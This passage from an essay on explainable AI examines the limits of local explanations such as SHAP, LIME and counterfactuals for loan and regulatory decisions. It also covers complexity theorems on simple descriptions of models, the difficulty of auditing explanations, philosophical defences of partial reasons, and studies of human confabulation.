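Lenders could also attach a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with two numbers, a radius r and a rate δ, such that the explanations of any two cases within distance r of the applicant differ by at most δ times the distance between them. If the applicant knows only that the model is differentiable and that its gradient never exceeds some size, the gradient at her own case is informative only when it comes with such a guarantee. An honest lender with the wiggly model could offer only a very weak guarantee, because the slope changes quickly from one ripple to the next.

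Stability, meaning that similar applicants get similar explanations, can conflict with giving useful advice. Suppose a lender accepts people who have lived at their address for less than one year or more than seven, and refuses everyone else. Someone who has been there three years is closer to the one-year cutoff, so an attribution meant as advice should give length of residence a negative number. For someone with five years, it should give a positive one. If the number changes gradually between three years and five, it must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point will be told that length of residence does not matter, even though it alone determines the decision. A method can avoid this only by jumping from negative to positive, which gives two nearly identical applicants opposite advice. The conflict requires a rule that is not monotonic, but the rule can be as simple as this one,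 with one feature and two cutoffs.

### What the recipient already knows

All of these results depend on F, the set of models that the recipient considers possible. A gradient is informative to someone who knows that the model is linear, but not to someone who thinks it could be any smooth function. If a lender used Taylor's eight-factor scorecard, which fits on a page, and told applicants nothing about its form, the explanations would be uninformative to them because of secrecy. A model with a billion parameters can still have informative gradients if the recipient knows that its gradient changes slowly. The theorems therefore do not separate complexity from secrecy as Selbst and Barocas do, and a lender can sometimes fix the failure by disclosing a general property of the model.

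The standard is also hard to meet when F is very large. Suppose F contains every continuous function with outputs between −1 and 1, and the recipient may query the model on a million cases of her choice. A continuous function can pass through all million answers and still match any labels on a fresh random sample, so the complexity does not fall. By this measure, a million correct answers are as uninformative as one SHAP explanation. The negative results partly reflect the old principle that nobody can learn an arbitrary function from finitely many facts about it. Günther and colleagues note that their negative results extend to any number of explanations if each is uninformative.

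Training may produce models that are much smoother than many of the continuous functions in F, but this has to be measured because the theorems cannot settle it. Günther and colleagues mention image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, while *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) links complicated gradient explanations to sharp changes in the network. Even if measurements showed that a model was smooth, this would help only a recipient who knew about them, because the theorems concern what she can infer about the model rather than what is true of it.

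A defender of reason-giving might object that an explanation only has to account for one decision and need not tell the applicant about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method computes its explanation by probing the model on other cases, so the explanation inevitably contains some information about what the model does in those cases. They also doubt that anyone could formally judge the quality of explanations while treating each in isolation. This reply explains their choice of framework better than it answers the objection. A person who learns that the lender refused her because of a bankruptcy has learned something about her own case, even if she can't predict anything about other people's.

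The objection is weaker when the applicant wants to act on the reasons. To get a different decision next time, she has to know how the model would decide a changed application, which is another case. To contest the decision as discriminatory, she has to know how the model treats people who differ from her. For these purposes, the theorems bear on both the third and fourth premises of the argument. Günther and colleagues have such uses in mind when they doubt that current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives some people a right to an explanation.

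### One attribution, two opposite models

Informativeness concerns everything an observer could learn. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) instead asked whether an attribution helps to answer a single question, such as whether a higher value of a feature would raise the score. Günther and colleagues cite this work in support of their conjecture. Bilodeau and colleagues considered attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if the numbers for all features add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average or baseline output. It is linear if the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline case to the applicant's.

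Two invented models show how such an attribution can fail. Each scores applicants only on years in their current job, and each of the five values is equally common:

| Years in job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 540 | 550 | 560 | 640 | 710 |
| Model B | 710 | 640 | 560 | 550 | 540 |

Model B is the mirror image of model A, so both have an average of 600, and both give 560 to an applicant with three years in the job. Because the models use only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 560 − 600, or −40, in both. If the cutoff is 600, another year in the job would get the applicant accepted under model A but lower her score by ten points under model B.

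She cannot tell from the number −40 which situation she is in. If she concludes "staying longer will help" with probability q, she is right with probability q under model A and 1 − q under model B, so her average across the two models is ½ for any q, the same as a coin toss. Adding more features to the scorecard does not help, because on a card that only adds points, SHAP computes each feature's number from that feature's points alone.

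The general theorem states that for moderately rich sets of models, a complete and linear attribution can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A set is rich enough, roughly, if it contains both a model and a counterpart like model B, and neural networks easily meet this condition. The result covers three common uses of attributions: describing how the model responds to small changes, finding features that the model should not be relying on, and advising people on how to get a better outcome. The theorem guarantees that there are pairs of models for which the attribution fails, but it does not establish how often a lender would use a model from such a pair. If the applicant knows that more years in a job never lower the score, she can rule out model B.

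Testing the model directly works better. A single query for an applicant identical except for a fourth year in the job returns 640 or 550, which answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude more generally that, once the question is specified, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many elaborate attribution methods. But the person who receives a refusal letter usually cannot run the lender's model, so developers and auditors can use this remedy more readily than she can.

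The example also shows that an explanation can be "informative" without indicating which direction she should move. An observer who knows that the model has one score for each of five values learns from the explanation, −40, that the other four scores average 610. This lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set, and Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative in cases of this kind if the sample is large enough.

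Correlated features cannot explain this failure, since the example has only one feature. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, likewise find that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect which features matter to a particular prediction, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. They propose explaining regions of cases instead, which again replaces a statement about one case with a statement about the cases around it.

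### Checking explanations from outside

So far we have assumed that the lender is honest. Recipients who distrust the lender might pool their letters and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many letters this would take in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They represent a local explanation as a region around the applicant's case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor fits this description directly, with a rule that gives everyone in the region the same outcome. LIME and gradient methods fit if we read them as a linear rule that holds nearby. SHAP does not fit, because it defines neither a region nor a rule.

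An explanation's local loss is the share of cases in its region where the simple rule and the model disagree. The auditor picks a tolerance γ, say 10%, and wants to estimate the share of explanations with a local loss of at least γ. The auditor sees n randomly drawn applicants, with the decision and the explanation each received, but cannot choose the applicants or inspect the model.

The number of applicants an audit needs depends mainly on locality, written λ, which is the share of the population inside the smallest region that any explanation uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this number must grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With substantially fewer applicants, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also describe a procedure that succeeds with a number of applicants proportional to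 1/λ, apart from terms that depend on the accuracy required. It splits the applicants into two groups and uses one group to test the explanations given to the other.

The proof of the lower bound divides the population into small regions and gives everyone in a region the same explanation, "all applicants like you are accepted." It then assigns the true decisions within each region at random by one of two methods, one of which makes slightly more of the explanations bad. An auditor who sees only a few people from each region cannot tell which method was used, even by combining evidence from many regions, because those few decisions have the same probabilities under both.

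The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider a population spread over three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with one outcome on the inner and outer spheres and the other on the middle one. Although this rule is simple, any linear explanation on a ball around a case on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With ten features that is one person in about 20,000, and with thirty it is one in about 69 trillion. An auditor who needs on the order of 1/λ applicants, where λ is the share of the population covered, would need far more people than exist in the thirty-feature case.

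The four-word anchor for restaurant reviews, by contrast, covers about 12% of texts, so roughly one review in eight could be used to test it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be audited when the data form a table with few features, and expect auditing to be difficult mainly for high-dimensional data such as images. An explanation that passes the audit may still not be trustworthy, since a rule can match the model closely and mislead people in some other way.

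This obstacle comes from complexity combined with restricted access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot check such explanations themselves and that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who could generate realistic cases inside one applicant's region and run the model on them would need only about 740 queries to estimate the local loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region was.

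## Theorems about the trade between simplicity and accuracy

A lender that cannot find a fair short list of reasons could describe its whole rule instead. Selbst and Barocas accept that this would have helped both of Taylor's applicants, whose scorecards fit on a page. But for some rules, every accurate description is long, whatever method or language the lender uses. This limit matters to the argument's second premise, because designers could avoid complex decisions if a simple rule always worked equally well.

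### Counting short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that carries it out. Switching from one programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed amount. A program written in one language can run in another if a translator is added to it, and the translator has the same length for every rule.

A rule can have low Kolmogorov complexity even when each decision under it involves many factors. For example, the rules for the committee vote and the 20 light switches can each be written in about one line of code.

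Most decision rules cannot be written as a short program. Ten yes/no features distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of applicant. A rule answers yes or no for each kind, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. There are 2^n programs of length n bits, so there are 2^101 − 1 programs of 100 bits or fewer. Each program carries out at most one rule, so fewer than one rule in 10^277 has a program of 100 bits or fewer.

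A lender can always describe a rule for ten yes/no features with a table of its 1,024 answers, which takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than one in 500 such rules have a description at least ten bits shorter than the table. The table would fit in a text message, but each additional yes/no feature doubles its size, so twenty features need about a million bits and thirty need about a billion.

The argument assumes only that one description cannot stand for two different rules, so it covers English sentences and diagrams as well as programs. But lenders do not choose their rules at random, and a scorecard that adds up points is one of the rare rules with a short program. Finding a short program for a trained model shows that the model's Kolmogorov complexity is at most that program's length, but no general procedure can rule out a still shorter one. Kolmogorov complexity is in this sense uncomputable.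 The theorems that use it establish that a limit exists, but a regulator cannot calculate that limit for a particular model.

### What a simpler description gets wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the model f, and K(g) the same for the explanation g. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, which would contradict the definition of K(f) because that program is shorter than K(f).

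The theorem guarantees only a single error, which may not matter to anybody. Suppose a lender uses 20 yes/no features and a simple scorecard, but reverses the scorecard's answer for 1,000 kinds of applicant picked at random. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, and an exact description of the rule almost certainly needs about that many. Yet the scorecard alone gives the right answer for 99.9% of the roughly one million kinds of applicant.

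Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This result is weaker than it sounds because the proof measures error by the worst single input, so one wrong yes-or-no answer counts as the largest possible error. The scorecard would fail as an explanation by that standard but pass almost any standard based on averages.

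A second result is about average error, for rules drawn at random. With enough yes/no features, almost every random rule disagrees with every short description on at least a quarter of all inputs. Rao states this for descriptions nearly as long as the full table, but the proof supports it only up to about 18% of the table's length. The example with ten features falls within that limit. The chance that any description of 100 bits or fewer gets more than three quarters of the 1,024 answers right is below one in 10^25, while guessing would get about half right.

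Many trained models are much smoother than a random rule, which allows shorter descriptions. Rao considers models with a Lipschitz bound L on how fast the output can change. One can describe such a model to within an error δ by dividing the input space into small cells and reporting one output for each. The number of cells grows roughly as (L/δ)^d, where d is the number of features. With ten slices per feature, three features give 1,000 cells, ten give ten billion, and thirty give 10^30.

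This is only an upper bound, since a shorter description may also work. A model that adds up thirty weighted features needs only thirty weights. Rao also gives a lower bound for all smooth models, but it fails for a model that gives everyone the same score, which is smooth and takes one line to describe. The counting argument is better evidence of exponential growth, though only for most yes/no rules and not for the ones lenders choose. Real data also tend to fill only a small part of the space, because many features move together. In Rao's example, 1,000-dimensional data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10.

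A description that covers only inputs close to one case can be far shorter than one that covers all inputs. In Rao's result, its length grows with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where L is the maximum rate at which the output changes with the input, r is the radius of the neighborhood, and δ is the acceptable error. Suppose a score changes by at most two points per $1,000 of income, and an error of ten points is acceptable. If an applicant scored 560, then "about 560" correctly describes the model for everyone who is otherwise like her and whose income is within $5,000 of hers.

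The proof works only when the neighborhood is small enough for one number to approximate every score in it, as in this example. For larger neighborhoods, Rao divides the area into cells but does not count the bits needed to record each cell's output. The short description is also a poor explanation because it includes no factors, so the applicant learns only that people very similar to her get about the same score.

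### Good performance in a complex environment

Rao's theorems compare a model with its explanation and leave open whether anyone needed such a complex model in the first place. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take into account how well the system performs. Their result covers systems with an element of chance, such as chatbots and image generators:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e_X| + 2 log(L|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

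- X is an input, and Y is an output that the environment pairs with it, such as a question and a good answer. E is the average over such pairs.
- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the AI gives to that output. Perplexity is 1/Q(Y|X), so −log Q(Y|X) is the log perplexity, which is low when the AI performs well.
- e_X is a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with input X. It is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants.
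- |e_X| is the length of that text in characters, and L is the largest number of bits that one character takes, such as 7 for plain English text.
- C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X. Its average measures the complexity of the environment.
- c is a constant that depends on neither the AI nor the environment.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that produces Y from X. With the explanation, a computer can reconstruct the AI's probabilities for a given input. It can then use a code that gives likely outputs short codewords, so the right output takes about −log Q(Y|X) bits. The explanation and the codeword together form the program, which cannot be shorter than C(Y|X). The term with 2 log is for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

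Suppose the right outputs have an average complexity of a million bits, and an AI performs well enough that its average log perplexity is 200,000 bits. Leaving aside c and the small logarithmic term, its explanations must average at least 800,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 114,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 words, per output. A shorter explanation would have to leave something out, unless the AI performed worse or the environment were simpler.

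The inequality matters when the right output is predictable but has no short program. Randomness alone is not enough. If Y is a million tosses of a fair coin, C(Y|X) is about a million, but even the best AI has a log perplexity of a million, so the explanation can be as short as "fair coin." In Suzuki and Wang's extreme case, the right output is always the same string, which has no short description. An AI that always produces this string performs perfectly, but every completely faithful explanation of the AI must contain the string in some form.

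The idea that ordinary language resembles this case is a hypothesis, since nobody can compute the complexity of the environment. Suzuki and Wang point out that text generators performed poorly until models became very large, which suggests that no short program can generate text well. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because there might be a short program that nobody has found.

A developer who publishes a model's code and weights has, in this sense, provided a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with seven billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. Someone reading day and night at a normal speed would get through about four billion bits a year, so reading the whole model would take seven years. The file size is only an upper limit on the model's complexity, but even a short description can be hard to follow.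 A few lines of code can print the digits of pi, but the record holder for reciting them had to memorize 70,000 digits with no obvious pattern.

The inequality barely constrains explanations of a single yes-or-no decision. A program that prints "refused" has the same short length whatever the application contains, so C(Y|X) never exceeds a small constant. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "refusal was certain" is a completely faithful explanation of one refusal, because it gives the probability of each outcome. The result matters for long outputs, or for many decisions taken together, such as a lender's answers to a million applicants. It therefore supports Selbst and Barocas's claim much more for descriptions of a whole system than for a letter explaining one loan decision.

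### Deciding what to leave out

Neither paper advises developers to stop explaining their systems. Complete faithfulness is a demanding standard, since a single wrong probability violates it, even for an output that nobody will ever see. Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on nearly faithful explanations to future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behavior that matter for its use, and want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. Rao recommends that regulators limit how complex and how inaccurate an explanation may be, allow less error in riskier uses, and set separate requirements for separate purposes.

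What an explanation can leave out depends on what its recipient has to decide. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) values an explanation by the expected improvement it makes possible on a specified decision task, so the same summary can be very useful for one decision and useless for another.

### The average case and the worst case

*Explaining Models* (Yang, Yoder and Zentefis, 2025) proves an extreme version of this contrast. A decision maker must choose among a finite number of actions and cannot understand the true model. She sees only a summary from a limited family, such as straight lines or polynomials up to a fixed degree. The method of summarizing must leave a model unchanged if it already belongs to the family. It must also be linear, so that the summary of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their summaries. Least-squares regression,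 which picks the member of the family with the smallest average squared error, meets both conditions.

In one of their examples, a regulator sets rules for self-driving cars, such as speed limits, the number of licenses, or the areas where the cars may drive. The inputs are conditions around the car, including lane markings, weather, traffic and visibility. The output is the expected net benefit of self-driving under each rule, counting both smoother traffic and accidents. The regulator's payoff is this benefit minus the cost of the rule.

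An example with one rule and two invented driving programs shows how the result works. The weather has five equally common grades, from clear (0) through light rain (1) to severe storms (4), and the table gives the net benefit in each.

| Weather grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Program B | 30 | −32 | 26 | 4 | 2 |

Least squares fits the same line, 10 − 2 × grade, to both programs. Both programs also have an average benefit of 6, because the errors of a least-squares line with a constant term average zero. If the rule costs 5, a regulator who cares about the average gains 1 by adopting it with either program, and she would make the same choice even if she understood every line of code.

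Yang and colleagues prove that this holds however complicated the true model is. The regulator can treat the line as if it were the model and still do as well as possible. The result requires that, for each action, conditions and outputs contribute separately to the payoff. It could fail if, for example, the regulator gave the same accident more weight in heavy traffic than on an empty road, because the average output would no longer be enough to choose the best action.

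A regulator who cares about the worst conditions needs to know whether she has program A, which never falls below 2, or program B, which does serious harm in light rain. The same line summarizes both programs, so she can't distinguish them from it. Yang and colleagues prove that if the true model could be any bounded function, no summary of this kind can improve her decision. Higher-degree polynomials don't help, because the summary is still a finite list of numbers and leaves the output open at all but finitely many of the infinitely many possible conditions.

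The regulator can avoid this result if she can rule out some models in advance. Suppose engineers establish that the benefit never rises as the weather gets worse. Program B is then impossible, and the regulator can infer from the line that the benefit is at least −2 in every grade. A program that scores 8 in the first four grades and −2 in the last reaches this minimum. She couldn't infer any minimum from the engineers' finding alone, so the line is useful even to a regulator who cares about the worst case.

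The favorable result for averages is also fragile, because it requires the regression to weight conditions exactly as they occur on the road. Suppose icy roads make up 1% of real driving but 1.1% of the test data. A summary that reports only an average is then wrong by a thousandth of the gap between the program's performance on ice and its performance elsewhere. This error could be any size if the gap could be, but a known limit on how badly the program performs on ice would limit the error.

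Yang and colleagues prove that, however small the sampling error, at least one error of that size (but not necessarily every one) makes a least-squares summary worthless to a decision maker who cannot rule out any bounded function. A developer with full access to an AI model can avoid this problem by computing the regression over the right mix of conditions, if that mix is known.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), which also studies regulators who see only simple summaries, concludes that tools for explaining average behavior are generally inefficient for oversight and that tools aimed at specific harms do better.

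### One person's case

Yang and colleagues do not discuss people who ask about a decision on their own case, but their theorems suggest that a summary that serves a regulator well may be useless to an individual, even if it is computed correctly. A refused applicant wants to know about her own application and the slightly different one she might submit next time, and has little interest in how the lender's model performs on average. She is like a passenger who travels only in light rain. The line predicts a benefit of 8 for that passenger, which is exactly right for program A and 40 too high for program B.

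The inference has limits, because the applicant need not plan for the worst case as the regulator does. If she accepts good odds, a summary that is right for most people will usually help her, as it would with the scorecard and its 1,000 exceptions. She also knows the lender's decision on her current application, so she is unsure only about the changed one. And if she knows that the model is smooth or monotonic, the worst-case theorem no longer applies. Such knowledge can also make a local explanation informative.

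Yang and colleagues suggest replacing explanations with recommendations when the worst case matters. Someone with access to the full model would work out the best action, and the decision maker would only have to follow the advice. A counterfactual such as "earn $2,000 more" gives a refused applicant similar advice, which the lender calculates from the model itself. But a recommendation works only if the adviser knows enough about the person's aims and circumstances, as the case of the applicant who lost points by changing jobs shows.

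## Philosophical arguments that an incomplete reason can still explain

Good explanations leave things out. If someone asks why a house burned down, "a short circuit" is a sensible answer, although the fire also needed oxygen and dry timber. Several philosophers would therefore reject the fourth premise of the argument from complexity, which holds that an explanation with large gaps does not serve the purposes for which people want reasons.

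### Choosing a few causes

David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash may result from an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own. Nobody could recite the whole history, so every explanation is partial. On this view, a letter that names four of a model's 40 factors explains a refusal, just as citing a bald tire explains a crash.

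In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton proposed a rule for choosing which causes to cite. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the other case. His example is paresis, a late complication that only a few people with syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis when Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, but it cannot explain why Jones has paresis when another syphilis patient does not. Tim Miller reviewed social science research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that people do ask for explanations of this kind and expect to hear only the significant causes.

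A short reason can fully explain why a very complex model treated two cases differently, if the cases differ in only a few features. Suppose a neural network with 40 features refuses one of two colleagues and approves the other, and their applications differ only in income and a missed payment. Those two features must account for the whole difference in outcome, because the other 38 were the same. Citing them therefore fully answers the question "Why did you refuse me and not her?", even if nobody can follow the network's calculations.

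Few applicants have such a twin. If the 40 features were independent coin tosses, two people would differ on 20 of them on average, and the chance that they differed on two or fewer would be below one in a billion. Correlations in real data make close matches more likely. But a refused applicant may simply want to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her. For Taylor's applicant who fell one point short, this contrast rules out none of the eight factors. Each seems to meet Lipton's condition, so a letter could list any four of them, and the contrast gives no reason to prefer one of the 70 possible letters to another.

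Citing the short circuit also explains the fire well because listeners can fill in the rest. They know that fires need oxygen, and that the house contained just as much oxygen on days when it didn't burn. An applicant who reads four factors out of 40 cannot supply the other 36 or work out how they combine. Lewis and Lipton are right that leaving out causes doesn't by itself make an explanation defective, but their examples rely on background knowledge that the applicant doesn't have.

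### Deliberate simplifications

Tools such as LIME do more than leave factors out, since they describe a complicated model by means of a much simpler one. Some critics call the result a rationalization. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out their objection in three steps:

1. The simple model computes a different function from the original.
2. It sometimes gives different predictions.
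3. An explanation with both of these faults probably provides no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because scientists gain understanding from models they know are false. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbors with a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-run benefit of returning favors.

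Fleisher argues that such idealizations make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors make no difference, and focus attention on one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME can do all of this. In one well-known case, a classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. That explanation left out nearly everything the classifier computed, but it still showed the developers what was wrong.

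Whether an idealization is harmless depends on where people use it. For carbon dioxide at about 27°C and a pressure of 1 bar, the ideal gas law differs by less than half a percent from the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of molecules. If the gas is squeezed into a hundredth of the volume, the ideal gas law predicts about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62, because molecular forces now matter much more. Physicists can use the simpler law safely because they have measured where it becomes inaccurate.

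A refused applicant usually has no such measurements. The lender in the earlier example counts debt against applicants who earn less than a certain amount, say $80,000, and in favor of those who earn more. For an applicant who earns $60,000, LIME fits its weighted sum to similar applications and correctly reports that less debt would help. The weighted sum leaves out the change at $80,000 because none of those applications list an income near that level. If she moves to a job that pays $85,000 and pays down her debt, the payments will lower her score.

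Fleisher defends this focus on small changes because people are more likely to make them. That is reasonable for an applicant who plans to stay in her job, but the omission is harmless only if the explanation holds across the changes she is considering. Flagging also depends on what the recipient knows. Physicists recognize "no interaction between molecules" as a deliberate falsehood, but an applicant can't tell whether a factor missing from her letter had no effect or ranked fifth and was left out.

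Fleisher argues only that methods such as LIME and SHAP can succeed in principle. He requires an explanation to be highly faithful to the model near the case being explained. He also concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter and that successful uses may be rare at present. Selbst and Barocas claim that giving specific reasons can fail, so both positions may be correct.

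Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that a short explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided it lets people predict what the system will do. One of his examples is a tool that uses 137 variables to predict reoffending. He writes that two of them, age and number of previous convictions, were enough to predict the tool's behavior.

The study he cites, by Dressel and Farid (2018), supports a weaker claim, that a rule with two variables predicted who would reoffend about as accurately as the tool, at roughly 67% against 65%. Two predictors with those accuracies could give different predictions for as many as 68% of defendants if their mistakes fell on different people. The rule's similar average accuracy is therefore not enough to make it an explanation of the tool's verdict on any one person.

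### Reasons with a purpose

Wachter and colleagues start from three things a person may want to do with a decision: understand it, contest it, or get a different one in future. They argue that none of these requires an account of the model's internal logic, which may involve millions of connected variables, so they avoid the question of how much of a model an explanation must describe. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, who can use it without knowing anything about the model.

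The defense is hardest to sustain when many counterfactuals are equally near. Suppose a model adds up many equally weighted yes/no features. An applicant has 40 unfavorable answers and would get the loan if at least three of them, no matter which, were different. She then has 9,880 equally small counterfactuals, one for each set of three answers. For cases with several counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a diverse selection that takes into account what they can change. Four counterfactuals with no features in common would include only 12 of her 40 unfavorable answers.

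This works well for getting a different decision. Following any of the four would change the outcome as long as the lender keeps the same model, and having several lets her pick the easiest. She might find all four impractical and never hear of a fifth that suits her, but the lender could fix that by asking what she can change.

The four counterfactuals may not be enough for her to contest the decision. Suppose that one of the 40 features is her neighborhood, and that it stands in for race. If the lender picks the four counterfactuals at random, neighborhood will appear in one of them 30% of the time. A lender that wants to hide it can always find four that leave it out, and the letter will still be true. Taylor's applicant has a milder form of this problem, because only eight factors could each have reversed his decision alone. A lender could list all eight, whereas it could not list all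 9,880 of her counterfactuals.

The letter helps her understand that the decision depended on the features it lists, but she may wrongly suppose that they mattered more than the others. One more sentence would correct this: "You had 40 unfavorable answers of equal weight and needed three fewer." However, that sentence describes the model's logic, and counterfactuals were supposed to make such a description unnecessary. The lender can also write it only because this model adds up its features. If the features interacted, the lender might have no short sentence to offer.

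### Whether people explain themselves any better

Human decision makers rarely explain themselves fully either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that many proposals for explainable AI apply a double standard. A person who has spent months on a decision will typically justify it in a few sentences and single out one factor as decisive. Judges have wide discretion over sentences and over which witnesses to believe, and appeal courts are reluctant to interfere. Judges are not expected to explain their decisions in terms of brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of automated decisions should likewise resemble ordinary reasons, for example by reporting how much weight each factor carried. They also think that more technical detail often makes an explanation less useful.

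Psychological experiments suggest that the reasons people give can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. No one mentioned its position, and when the interviewer asked, nearly everyone denied that position had played a part.

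In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as what detergent came to mind. Learning pairs like "ocean-moon" raised the frequency of related answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

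People also credited factors that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage predicted almost the same effect. This suggests that people explain their reactions partly from shared assumptions about what ought to affect them.

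In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when later remarks were counted generously. In the other trials, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some cited details found only in the photograph they had rejected, such as earrings. Independent raters found these reasons no less specific or confident than those participants gave for their real choices.

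Critics have disputed how much such findings show. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study confuses a process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper may know that she compared the fabrics and chose the last pair, but not know why that pair seemed better. On this view people have some knowledge of how they decide, but someone who asks what caused a refusal wants to know the causes, which are what the shopper gets wrong.

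Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also noted that a factor can double the frequency of an answer without being its most important cause, so a student who said she liked the Tide box may have been partly right.

Another reply is that giving a reason affects what a person does next, whereas a LIME explanation doesn't change the model it explains. A recruiter who tells a candidate that he lacks experience can expect complaints if she hires someone with even less experience the following week, so she has a motive to follow the same reason in later decisions. Follow-up experiments on choice blindness support this. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had given reasons for, even though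 they had originally rejected it. Strandberg and colleagues misled people in the same way about their political opinions, and the resulting change in opinion was still present a week later, especially among those who had argued for the new opinion.

This difference is real, but it does not help the first candidate, who still has a false account of why he was rejected. It is also not unique to people, since a lender that promised to honor its counterfactuals would be bound by its reasons too.

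People can also answer follow-up questions. A rejected candidate can ask the recruiter whether she would have hired someone with the same record but a different background. The experiments give little reason to trust the recruiter's answer, even if it is sincere. An auditor with access to a model can test this by changing one input and running the model again, which correctly shows what the model would decide for that input. Applicants rarely have such access, so in practice they may only be able to question a human decision maker.

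In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be no more transparent than machines but argues that the hidden processes in people are safer. Human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people know roughly what to expect even from a stranger's hunches. AI systems vary with their data and goals, and might discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill doesn't measure this difference, but if he is right, it helps explain why a few words from a loan officer can be enough, since the applicant already knows much of what loan officers care about. The experiment with the novel shows the weakness of relying on such knowledge, because the students agreed about the crib passage and were wrong.

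The double-standard argument works best against rules that would ban a model for being no more open than the official it replaces. It is a much weaker defense of incomplete reasons, because a judge whose stated reasons misdescribe why she decided as she did fails the defendant, and so does a machine whose stated reasons are equally inaccurate.

### From the model to the world

Even a complete and accurate explanation of a model may leave open whether the model's grounds are good. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine scientists who train a predictive model, extract a faithful explanation of it, and conclude that the world works as the explanation describes. They argue that this inference is invalid no matter how accurate the model or how faithful the explanation. Accuracy means that the model's predictions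 match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither establishes that the model reaches its predictions the way nature produces the outcomes.

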